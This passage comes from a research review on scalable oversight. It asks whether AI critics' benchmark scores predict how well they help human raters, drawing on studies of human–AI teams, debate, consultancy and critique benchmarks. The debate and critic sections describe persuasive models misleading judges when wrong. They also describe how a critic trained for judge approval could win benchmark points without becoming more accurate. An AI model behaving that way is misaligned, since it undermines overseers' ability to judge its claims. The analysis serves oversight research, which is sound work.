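An earlier experiment had a much more hopeful result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an Anthropic model while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and others from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story.

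| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people using the model beat both their own unaided accuracy and the model's best by about 10 points or more. The experiment was small, with results from four people for each kind of question and 100 questions per condition. A fifth person was recruited for each kind, but the team left these two out because the design called for people who knew less than the model, and they scored 84% and 89% without help, well above it. The team acknowledges that excluding the best performers makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters don't.

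Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset from the same team. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This would make the person and model together more accurate than either alone, even if nobody judged whether the model's arguments were sound.

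The message counts alone don't prove this, because people would probably ask more about harder questions anyway, and get more of them wrong. But rough arithmetic shows that the explanation is enough to account for the participants' score. With four options, someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the unaided score of 57.2%. If that person instead copied the model's direct answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was as accurate on those questions as on the others, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored.

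The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72% with the model's direct answers and 77% with its best prompting method, compared with an observed 76.8%. So participants could also have reached this score without any skill at judging the model, although their notes describe some. They asked the model for quotes and searched the story for them, much as the fact-checking raters could follow the selected evidence back to its source. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on this task.

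A rater who knows when to defer to the model produces better labels than either would alone, but this advantage may not last. As models learn more of what raters know, there are fewer questions on which a rater can correct the model from memory, and the assisted score falls back towards the deference baseline. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose topics on which participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and the advantage was absent.

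### What hundreds of experiments have in common

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

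When people were better at the task than the system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. The table below shows two of those tasks alongside the results from earlier in this section.

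| Task and source | People alone | Copying the assistant | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence sentences, evidence shown (Jain and colleagues) | 67% | 61% | 73% |
| Same sentences, practised raters, full output shown (Jain and colleagues) | 74% | 61% | 70% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, by chat (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Same subjects, with online research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% (ten people) | 75% | 74% |
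| MMLU (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 57–66% | 75% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel-review and bird assistants each scored 73% on their own. The hotel assistant improved people's scores more, by 14 points over working alone, compared with 9 for the bird assistant. But participants using the hotel assistant scored 4 points lower than if they had copied all its answers, while those using the bird assistant scored 17 points higher. Which assistant looks more helpful therefore depends on whether a study compares assisted people with people alone or with the assistant alone.

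The raters in the second row did much better than the assistant alone, but they would have done better still without its help, so the deference baseline can't replace the unaided one.

The pooled results also offer some support, though only loose, for the predictive validity of standalone benchmark scores. Gains over people working alone tended to be larger when the AI system was the stronger party (*g* = 0.74 in that group). This could mean that better systems help more. But a system can also be the stronger party because the people are weak, and weak performers have more room to improve. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

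Most of these experiments predate chatbots. The team's update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. It found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI system's own score. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The general pattern is more believable because it agrees with the earlier, conventional review.

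The two reviews differ on the effect of explanations, which matters here because a critique is largely an explanation. The 2024 review found that showing explanations made no significant difference, while the update associates them with larger gains over people alone. Tasks and systems also varied across the studies, so neither result establishes causation. DeepMind's experiment deliberately varied the explanation, which helped or hurt depending on whether the assistant was right. An average over many studies could therefore show that explanations help or that they don't, depending on how accurate the assistants were.

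### Applying this to critics

How much an assistant helps raters depends on much more than its standalone accuracy. The result changed with the display, the raters' skill and how much the raters' knowledge overlapped with the assistant's, even when the assistant was equally accurate. Nothing about critics suggests that they would be different. The sizes of the effects don't carry over to critics, though, because they come from particular tasks where every item had two to four possible answers.

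If raters copied every verdict from the critic, their assisted accuracy would match the critic's standalone accuracy, and a benchmark of verdicts on similar items would predict it perfectly, but only because the raters contributed nothing. A strong correlation between benchmark scores and assisted accuracy is therefore not enough to show that critics help people judge. The assisted raters also have to catch some of the errors that the critic misjudges or misses.

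These studies are less informative about critics that find nothing. The fact-checker labelled a sentence accurate or inaccurate, so raters could follow it in either direction. A critic that finds no flaw may stay silent, and people might treat silence as weaker advice than explicit approval. Silence can still mislead, judging by the code reviewers who stopped searching outside the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned. None of the experiments in this section compares silence with explicit approval.

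The studies also report accuracy, which combines missed errors with wrongly rejected answers. When calculating the deference baseline for critics, it helps to count these separately. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, rejecting every answer that critic A objected to would catch 80 of the 100 errors and reject 45 sound answers. Raters using A caught 79.8 errors and wrongly rejected 13.5 sound answers, so they helped by filtering out false alarms. Reporting only that their catch rate rose from 60% to 80% would credit them with catches that A could have made alone and omit this filtering.

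On an open-ended task, a critic may not give a verdict that a rater could copy. It might list six complaints about a summary that is still good enough to use, and rejecting every summary it complains about would mean rejecting nearly all of them. Researchers would need a rule for turning a list of complaints into a rating. The 2022 summary study came close by keeping whichever answer had the less severe critique, but a person rated the severity. For a true deference baseline, the critic would have to rate severity itself. That would leave out the rater's judgement of how much each flaw matters, which may be the most useful thing raters add.

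## Studies that gave people models of different strength

Most of the experiments so far gave every participant the same assistant, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring one would have helped more. Testing that requires a study in which different people use different models. The five studies in this section come closest, but none compares several models that write critiques, so applying their results to critics is an inference.

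The results bear on three claims. The first is that people do better, on average, with higher-scoring models. The second is that the gap between two models shrinks once people use them. The third is that the ranking reverses, so that people do better with the lower-scoring model. Only a reversal would mislead someone who uses a benchmark to choose between two critics.

The rater formula predicts that gaps will shrink even if nothing goes wrong. If two critics differ only in m, their recall on the errors raters miss, then

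gap in assisted catch rate = (1 − h) × a × gap in m

With an unaided catch rate (h) of 0.6 and an acceptance rate (a) of 0.9, the gap in catch rate is 0.36 times the gap in m, so raters caught only 7.2 more errors per 100 with critic B than with critic A, despite B's 20-point lead in m. The gap shrinks further if raters catch more errors alone or reject more valid critiques. A small difference between two assisted groups therefore does not prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, but detecting it takes more participants.

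### Programmers with seven code models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 243 people, mostly computer science students, spend 35 minutes on short programming tasks. A control group worked without a model. Everyone else had one of seven models, which either completed code as the person typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models came from four families: CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in rising order of performance on HumanEval, a standard benchmark of small programming problems that a model solves alone.

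People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with CodeLlama-7b took about 10 seconds longer. People were faster with the other models, by 64 seconds with CodeLlama-34b, 78 with GPT-3.5 and 60 with GPT-4o, though only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it (interval 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster). GPT-4o brought no significant improvement over GPT-3.5.

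Mozannar and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains make programmers more productive, but not proportionally, and that further gains may stop mattering after some point. The advantage over the weakest model is reasonably well supported, but the levelling-off is less certain because the interval for GPT-3.5's advantage is wide enough to include the 22.8% gain from the previous step. The GPT-4o group also took part later than the others, so the comparison with GPT-3.5 isn't randomised.

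One reason for a levelling-off could be that the models weren't given the task description unless the participant typed it in. A stronger model's ability is of little use without information about what the person wants, and participants complained about missing context with both strong and weak models.

The results also varied by type of task. With all the models pooled, model assistance cut the time for data-manipulation tasks by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but it added 11.4% to the time for algorithmic problems. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so the models helped least on the kind of task that the benchmark measures. The evidence for this breakdown is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a critic will help most in the domain where developers tested it.

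The ranking did reverse on one measure, how much people liked the help. Programmers accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's code completions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, and rated it less helpful (3.3 out of 10 against 4.2), although they worked faster with it. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance. Slow replies may have contributed to the low rating, since CodeLlama-34b's chat version took about 10 seconds to respond and the other two took about 5. Studies of deployed code reviewers often rely on acceptance rates because they are easy to collect, but this result suggests that acceptance rates could rank critics in the wrong order.

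### A 25-point gap between two chatbots

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared only two models but had more people and many more questions. The researchers took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgements from MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues also used. For the main study they recruited 650 people online and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Some participants answered each question alone before consulting the model, while others could consult it straight away.

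Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. People using GPT-4o were also more accurate than people using Llama-3.1-8b, but only by 9 points when they went straight to the model and 5 points when they answered the question themselves first. Chang and colleagues note that someone might reasonably choose a small model that runs on the user's own device if it performs only slightly worse with real users.

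The gap between the two models was smaller when people used them, because participants corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes but got some questions wrong that the stronger model alone got right. With GPT-4o, people did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

Most of the losses came from how participants asked their questions. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model always got right alone but that a participant using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations, and Llama-3.1-8b in only 23%. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the participant asked a related but different question or left out a necessary number. Only 34% of all conversations matched benchmark conditions, with the participant entering the question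 almost word for word and submitting the model's answer.

This source of error should matter less for critics, because a critic normally receives the question and the answer directly, so a rater can't garble them. The gap between two critics could therefore shrink less than the gap between these chatbots did. The 36% and 23% of cases in which the participant saw a correct answer and didn't use it are more relevant, because a rater might similarly dismiss a valid critique.

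With a model's help, the participants who answered first corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The first figure corresponds closely to m × a in the rater formula, and the second to d, the share of their own catches that raters give up. Both percentages pool the two models. Calculating them separately from the published data would show whether GPT-4o's lead was smaller than expected because people failed to make corrections or because they abandoned right answers.

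Chang and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy on a question predicted how much people improved on that question. The correlation was 0.26 for participants who used the model right away and 0.27 for those who answered before using it, so the model's accuracy accounted for only about 7% of the variation in improvement. Its correlation with people's final accuracy was higher, at 0.45 and 0.46, but Chang and colleagues would expect 0.88 to 0.94 if people with a model performed just like the model alone.

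These correlations are across questions, not across models, so they don't show that benchmarks fail to rank models. They are also low partly because improvement is the difference between two noisy estimates, and because people can't improve on a question they would have got right anyway. For a critique benchmark, the equivalent finding would be that a critic's success on an item only weakly predicts how much it helps raters on that item. The critic's average score could still predict how much it helps raters overall.

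The benchmark's answer format also mattered. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the models' accuracy differed from that of the people using them by 21 points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. A critique benchmark might likewise predict rater results better if the critic writes what a rater would read, rather than only a step number or a verdict.

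### Simulating the user

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is expensive, so Chang and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o to imitate their participants. The simulator receives a question, writes a first message to the assistant, and then continues the conversation or chooses an answer. They trained it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. To test it, they compared how often simulated and real users correctly answered each of the other 159.

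| Predictor of real users' accuracy | Correlation, users of GPT-4o | Correlation, users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulator was a worse predictor than the model's own accuracy. It made too few of the mistakes people make, so it overestimated how well they would do. Training fixed much of this, and the trained simulator predicted clearly better than the model's own accuracy for GPT-4o but only slightly better for Llama-3.1-8b.

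The test used new questions but the same two assistants, so it doesn't show whether the simulator can predict how people will do with a model nobody has tried yet, which a developer would want to know. The simulator also predicts people's final accuracy, not their improvement. A simulated rater for critiques would need training on records of real raters accepting and rejecting critiques, including false ones, and it might go out of date as critics start making different kinds of mistakes.

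### Three models and the public's medical decisions

The stronger model kept a small lead in ChatBench, but large differences between models nearly disappeared in a study of medical self-assessment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient with everyday symptoms. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

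| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Named a relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the user's final answer, average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

When the models worked alone, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 on choosing a course of action. When people used the models, no group of users differed significantly from the control group, and the test statistics that Bean and colleagues report imply that each group scored within about 2 points of it. The three groups of users could therefore have differed from each other by at most 3 or 4 points.

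All three groups with a model did significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. People with a model named one in at most 34.5% of their answers, compared with 47% in the control group, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The control group used their usual sources, so the comparison doesn't show that people did worse with a model than they would have with no help.

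Command R+ was the least likely model to name a relevant condition when it worked alone, but the most likely to mention one to the user. Its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions. Even in a study this large, the intervals overlap a good deal for most of these comparisons, so this is only a hint that rankings can change between stages.

Part of the loss came from users leaving out symptoms, as in ChatBench. The rest came from how users handled the models' suggestions, which is more relevant to critics. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users' final answers included one only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the correct suggestions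 than if they had chosen at random.

A rater who sees several claimed flaws faces a similar choice. If raters can't tell valid claims from false ones, a critic with higher recall and lower precision will mostly give them more false claims to believe. Raters can check more in code and mathematics than in a list of symptoms, so they may do better there. Open-ended work probably falls in between.

Bean and colleagues also tested two substitutes for a study with people. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how people did in each scenario, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rate for real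 users. Their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real users on naming conditions and weakly related on choosing a course of action.

These comparisons are also mostly across scenarios, of which there were only ten. They show that a good score on questions about gallstones doesn't mean that people with gallstones will get good help from the model. They are weaker evidence about whether a model that is better overall will help people more, because the study had just three models, all from 2024. The simulated patients were not trained on real conversations, and they failed in much the same way as Chang and colleagues' untrained simulator.

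### Translators shown suspected errors

The study nearest to critique gave people marked errors instead of answers. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts. In the main task, 24 translators worked on the same texts, with six in each of four groups. One group saw plain text, and the other three saw highlights on words that might be wrong:

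- The "oracle" highlights marked words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.
- The "supervised" highlights came from XCOMET, a model trained on human annotations of translation errors.
- The "unsupervised" highlights marked words where the translation model itself was uncertain.

Sarti and colleagues scored the highlights by comparing them with the changes made by translators who had seen no highlights. Precision is the share of highlighted text that those translators changed, and recall is the share of their changes that fell on highlighted text.

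| Highlights | Italian, precision | Italian, recall | Dutch, precision | Dutch, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 6% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
| Unsupervised | 11% | 37% | 22% | 31% |
| Supervised | 14% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Oracle | 18% | 55% | 28% | 40% |

The oracle highlights had the highest recall in both languages, but they helped translators little more than the automatic ones did. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and the quality ratings of the finished translations were similar across groups. In a more detailed count, Italian translations made with the oracle highlights had fewer remaining errors, while the differences in Dutch were smaller. This modestly supports the claim that better detection helps.

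The scoring method may explain part of this weak result. It counts the problems that translators fix without any highlights, and the oracle highlights mark problems that other translators had noticed. The oracle set could therefore have much higher overall recall than the other sets without a much higher m.

Sarti and colleagues also inserted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "no" that reversed the meaning of a medical finding. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without them. Only the unsupervised method marked all 13 in both languages, although it had lower precision than the supervised method in both and did worse than the oracle on every measure in the table. Thirteen errors are too few to rank the methods, but a detector with an unremarkable average score can still do well on the errors that matter most.

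The translators didn't notice this benefit. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and those with oracle highlights were no more enthusiastic than the rest. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence after seeing errors that weren't highlighted, which takes longer but guards against over-reliance.

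With the same highlights, Italian translators changed more than twice as much text as those who worked without them, while Dutch translators changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors could partly explain the difference. But only three people per language worked without highlights, so one or two unusual translators could have shifted the baseline considerably. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of translators were slower with highlights on medical abstracts, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts.

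Highlights, like the circles on chest X-rays, mark a spot without explaining why. Written critiques can include an explanation, so differences in m might show up more clearly in results from studies that use them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights might work better alongside a proposed correction.

### When better arguments mislead

None of the studies so far gives clear evidence that a stronger model can make people less accurate. The best evidence for this is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), but most of it comes from models acting as judges. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a short story without seeing the story. The models advising the judge could read and quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine.

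Advice came in two main forms. In a debate, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge (or a model standing in for the judge) asked it questions.

Khan and colleagues varied the advisers' skill by using different models and by having them write several arguments and keep the one another model found most persuasive. They measured a debater's persuasiveness with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players:

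chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. A debater with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The rating depends only on whom the judge believes, not on who is right, so it is more like the approval score in some critique benchmarks than a measure of accuracy.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the more persuasive of 20 debater versions led to more accurate judgements. The same pattern held for two other model judges. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate judgements.

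The difference lies in which side gains more from skill. In a debate, both sides improve together, so accuracy rises only if the side with the right answer improves more. It did, probably in part because the text contained better quotes for that side. When Khan and colleagues took away the quotes, model judges became less accurate. A consultant has no opponent, and the judge's accuracy is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − w)

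where p is how often the judge believes a consultant who is right, and w is how often the judge believes one who is wrong. Suppose p is 80% and w is 40%, giving an accuracy of 70%. If practice at persuasion raises p to 85% and w to 55%, the consultant wins more often but accuracy falls to 65%. Khan and colleagues observed this kind of change. They suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room for improvement at arguing for wrong ones.

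### What people did with weaker debaters

Khan and colleagues' main test with people used only the strongest version of GPT-4-Turbo, so it can't show whether better debaters help people more. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with consultancies, which have a single adviser, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments.

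A smaller experiment gave people two weaker debaters. It used a different set of 32 questions, so comparisons with the main test are approximate.

| Debater | Elo rating from model judges | Human accuracy in debates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 141 | 88% |
| Claude 2.1 | 79 | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | −60 | Lower, and similar to Claude 2.1 |

Human accuracy with both weaker debaters was below the 86% to 92% that Khan and colleagues found in all their earlier tests of debates with GPT-4 models. This gives some support to the claim that stronger debaters help human judges too. But based on the ratings, Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 in 69% of debates, and GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 2.1 in only 59%. Human accuracy differed visibly only across the smaller gap, between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models find different arguments persuasive.

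This is a problem for any benchmark that uses a model to grade the text of critiques. The grader may correctly score one critic far above another by its own standard, even if both help raters equally.

In consultancy, the finding that more skilled consultants lower accuracy comes from model judges. People found the two weaker consultants less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo whether they were right or wrong, or at least their persuasiveness differed less between the two cases. This is consistent with a skilled consultant being more dangerous when it is wrong, but it doesn't show that people's overall accuracy falls as consultants improve.

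### Persuasiveness without precision

Like a consultant, a critic usually argues one side, and no opponent rebuts it. Unlike a consultant, it isn't assigned that side at random, so a better critic should be wrong less often. This can outweigh the harm from its more persuasive mistakes.

The earlier figures can illustrate this if we treat p as the share of valid critiques that raters accept and w as the share of false alarms they accept. Suppose 60% of a critic's claims are valid, and p and w are 80% and 40%. Raters then judge 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72% of its claims correctly. A more persuasive critic, with p at 85% and w at 55%, has these results:

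| Share of the persuasive critic's claims that are valid | Share of its claims that raters judge correctly |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 67.5% | 72% |
| 80% | 77% |

The more persuasive critic does harm if its precision stays at 60%, and it needs a precision of 67.5% to have no net effect. Training a critic to write critiques that a judge approves of could raise p and w without raising precision. The critic would then score higher on a benchmark that rewards the same qualities, while raters got worse at judging its claims.

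### Which claims the results support

The studies support the three claims to different degrees.

| Study | People do better with higher-scoring help | The gap shrinks with people | The ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues, seven code models | Yes, compared with the weakest model | Possibly, but the intervals are wide | Only for acceptance and helpfulness ratings |
| Chang and colleagues, two chatbots | Yes | Yes, from 25 points to 9 or 5 | No |
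| Bean and colleagues, three chatbots | No clear sign | Yes, from 16 points to 4 or less | Hints only |
| Sarti and colleagues, three sets of highlights | Slightly, mainly in Italian | Suggestive | No clear sign |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Yes with model judges, partly with people | One large gap vanished with people | No |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | No | Not tested | Yes, with model judges |

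Studies with human participants most directly support the finding that gaps between models shrink when people use them, and ChatBench is the best example. The evidence that higher scores help is strongest where one model is much weaker than the others. Higher scores clearly went with lower accuracy only in consultancy, where the scores measured persuasiveness and the judges were models. Two or three models per study are far too few to estimate how closely scores correlate with human results.

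Reversals are most likely between critics with similar scores. Suppose one critic has an m of 0.60 and another 0.55, and raters defer equally to both. If raters accept 90% of the second critic's valid critiques, the second critic helps more whenever raters accept less than 82.5% of the first's. Slightly less clear writing could cause that difference. If the second critic's m were only 0.30, raters would have to accept less than 45% of the first's valid critiques before the ranking reversed. A benchmark may therefore be good enough to rule out a poor critic but not to choose between the top two.

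## Whether scores from mathematics and code carry over to open-ended work

Most critique benchmarks consist largely of problems with a definite answer, so a developer who wants a critic for summaries, advice or research reviews will often have to choose one by its score on mathematics or code. None of the available studies uses human raters to test whether critics chosen this way help with open-ended work. The closest evidence concerns whether a critic's score on one kind of work predicts its score on another.

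### A faulty program and a faulty recipe

One problem in the FindTheFlaws collection is to write a program that prints the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. The faulty solution sorts the heights and prints them from the top, but skips any height equal to the one before it. If the two tallest mountains are both 3,000 metres high, it prints two heights instead of three.

Code is convenient for a critique benchmark because the problem has one right output, the error is on a particular line, and a machine can check whether the critique is correct. A good critique has to name the faulty line and give an input that makes the program fail. A rater who doubts the critique can run the program on that input. Mathematics is similar, since a benchmark can compare the final answer with a known one and experts can often agree on the first wrong step.

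In an example of the other kind from *CriticEval*, someone asks how to make escargot, and a model tells them to put the snails in a container under a damp cloth, or in a plastic bag, and refrigerate them overnight. The benchmark's reference critique is that the answer leaves out the cleaning, the ingredients and the cooking. This is valid, but few raters would need a model to point it out.

The benchmark's corrected answer would be a harder test for a critic. Its steps are to soak the snails in salted water, rinse them, cover them with garlic butter and bake them for about 15 minutes. It leaves out boiling, which normally comes before baking in recipes for live snails, yet it looks complete. Because the answer contains no contradictions, a critic would need knowledge of what such recipes usually include to find the omission. It should also explain that the omission matters for live snails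 but not for tinned ones, which are already cooked. The rater has no program to run and would have to look up other recipes. Even then, two sensible raters could disagree about whether the flaw is serious.

The benchmark's instructions to its annotators differ in the same way. Annotators check mathematics and code only for correctness, but for chat they consider factual errors, readability, usefulness, relevance and detail. Two annotators could agree on every flaw in a chat answer and still give it different marks because one cares more about detail. A critic for open-ended work therefore has to judge which flaws matter, and a test of finding the first wrong step doesn't measure that.

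### Rankings across nine tasks

CriticEval covers nine tasks, so its results can be used to check whether rankings carry over. Four of the tasks are mathematics or code, and the other five are translation, chat, question answering, summaries and harmlessness (judging whether an answer would help someone do harm). In the main test, 35 models each critiqued about 50 answers per task, and GPT-4 marked the critiques out of 10 by comparing them with references that people had checked and edited.

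The table compares the ten proprietary models' average scores on mathematics and code with their scores on chat, one of the least mechanical tasks. The last column, d², is the squared difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Mathematics and code | Rank | Chat | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.53 | 1 | 8.54 | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-4 | 6.67 | 2 | 8.30 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-Max | 5.44 | 3 | 7.98 | 3 | 0 |
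| ErnieBot Pro | 5.27 | 4 | 6.63 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Instant | 4.57 | 5 | 5.42 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.34 | 6 | 6.84 | 5 | 1 |
| Baichuan2 Turbo | 3.70 | 7 | 7.20 | 4 | 9 |
| MiniMax | 3.63 | 8 | 5.73 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.54 | 9 | 6.31 | 7 | 4 |
| PaLM | 2.27 | 10 | 4.84 | 10 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 34. For n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 204 / 990 = 0.79

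The apparent transfer comes almost entirely from the top three models and the bottom one, which have the same rank in both lists. All the disagreement is among the six in between. If we leave out the other four, the squared differences still add up to 34, but n falls to 6 and the correlation becomes 1 − 204 / 210 = 0.03. Someone choosing among the six by their marks on mathematics and code would have learned almost nothing about their order on chat.

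Because the result depends on the task and the models, the next table repeats the calculation with summaries and with other groups of models. Its last column compares the two open-ended tasks with each other.

| Models compared | Mathematics and code with chat | Mathematics and code with summaries | Chat with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Ten proprietary models | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
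| Ten models that scored 3 to 4 on mathematics and code | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Middle six proprietary models | 0.03 | 0.66 | −0.14 |

Across all 35 models, scores on mathematics and code predict scores on both open-ended tasks, chat and summaries, very well. They do so at least as well as chat scores predict summary scores, perhaps partly because they are averaged over four tasks, which reduces noise. Among models of similar strength, the correlations are mostly lower and vary a great deal. For the middle six models, chat scores don't predict summary scores either, so poor transfer among similar models isn't limited to mathematics and code.

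Some of this variation must be noise, since each score for chat or summaries rests on about 50 critiques and many of the gaps are small. But at least one reversal appears to be real. Claude Instant scored below GPT-3.5 on chat and well above it on summaries. *CriticEval* also reports a separate development set, which shows the same reversal (5.43 for Claude Instant against 6.51 for GPT-3.5 on chat, and 7.17 against 5.61 on summaries). Claude Instant also had the higher average on mathematics and code in both sets. A developer who relied on that average would have picked Claude Instant, which was the better critic for summaries but the worse one for chat.

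The way CriticEval marks critiques could bias these correlations in either direction. GPT-4 marks every task, so a writing style it scores highly could raise a model's marks on all of them and inflate the agreement between rankings. GPT-4 also drafted the references, which may raise the marks of its own critiques. But marks on open-ended tasks are probably less reliable. When *CriticEval* compared models' grades of critiques with people's, the average correlation was about 0.23 on mathematics and code but only 0.03 on the other tasks. GPT-4 did much better than the average model, at 0.63 over all tasks, but if its grades are also less reliable on open-ended tasks, the extra noise would hide some real agreement between rankings.

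### The exception in FindTheFlaws

FindTheFlaws allows a second check with newer models and a stricter test, in which the critic must describe the same error as an expert. The table shows how often five models did so in three of its subject areas.

| Model | Mathematics and related subjects | Surgery | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 81.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.2% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
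| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.9% | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 74.7% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.4% | 44.9% | 34.7% |

The models rank in the same order in surgery, the medical exam questions and Lojban as in mathematics, so the rank correlation is 1 for each. It is 0.9 for graduate-level science and for critiques of arguments about code. In law, o3-mini drops from first to fourth and the correlation falls to 0.4. With only five models, about a quarter of all possible orders would have a correlation of at least 0.4 with the mathematics ranking.

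The law set is also small. Its 196 flawed sentences come from arguments about just ten questions, and the 95% interval for o3-mini runs from 27% to 65%, so o3-mini's exact rank is uncertain. The correlation would be 0.7 if it belonged third and 0 if it belonged last. But the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at 75%, so o3-mini's fall from first place is unlikely to be chance.

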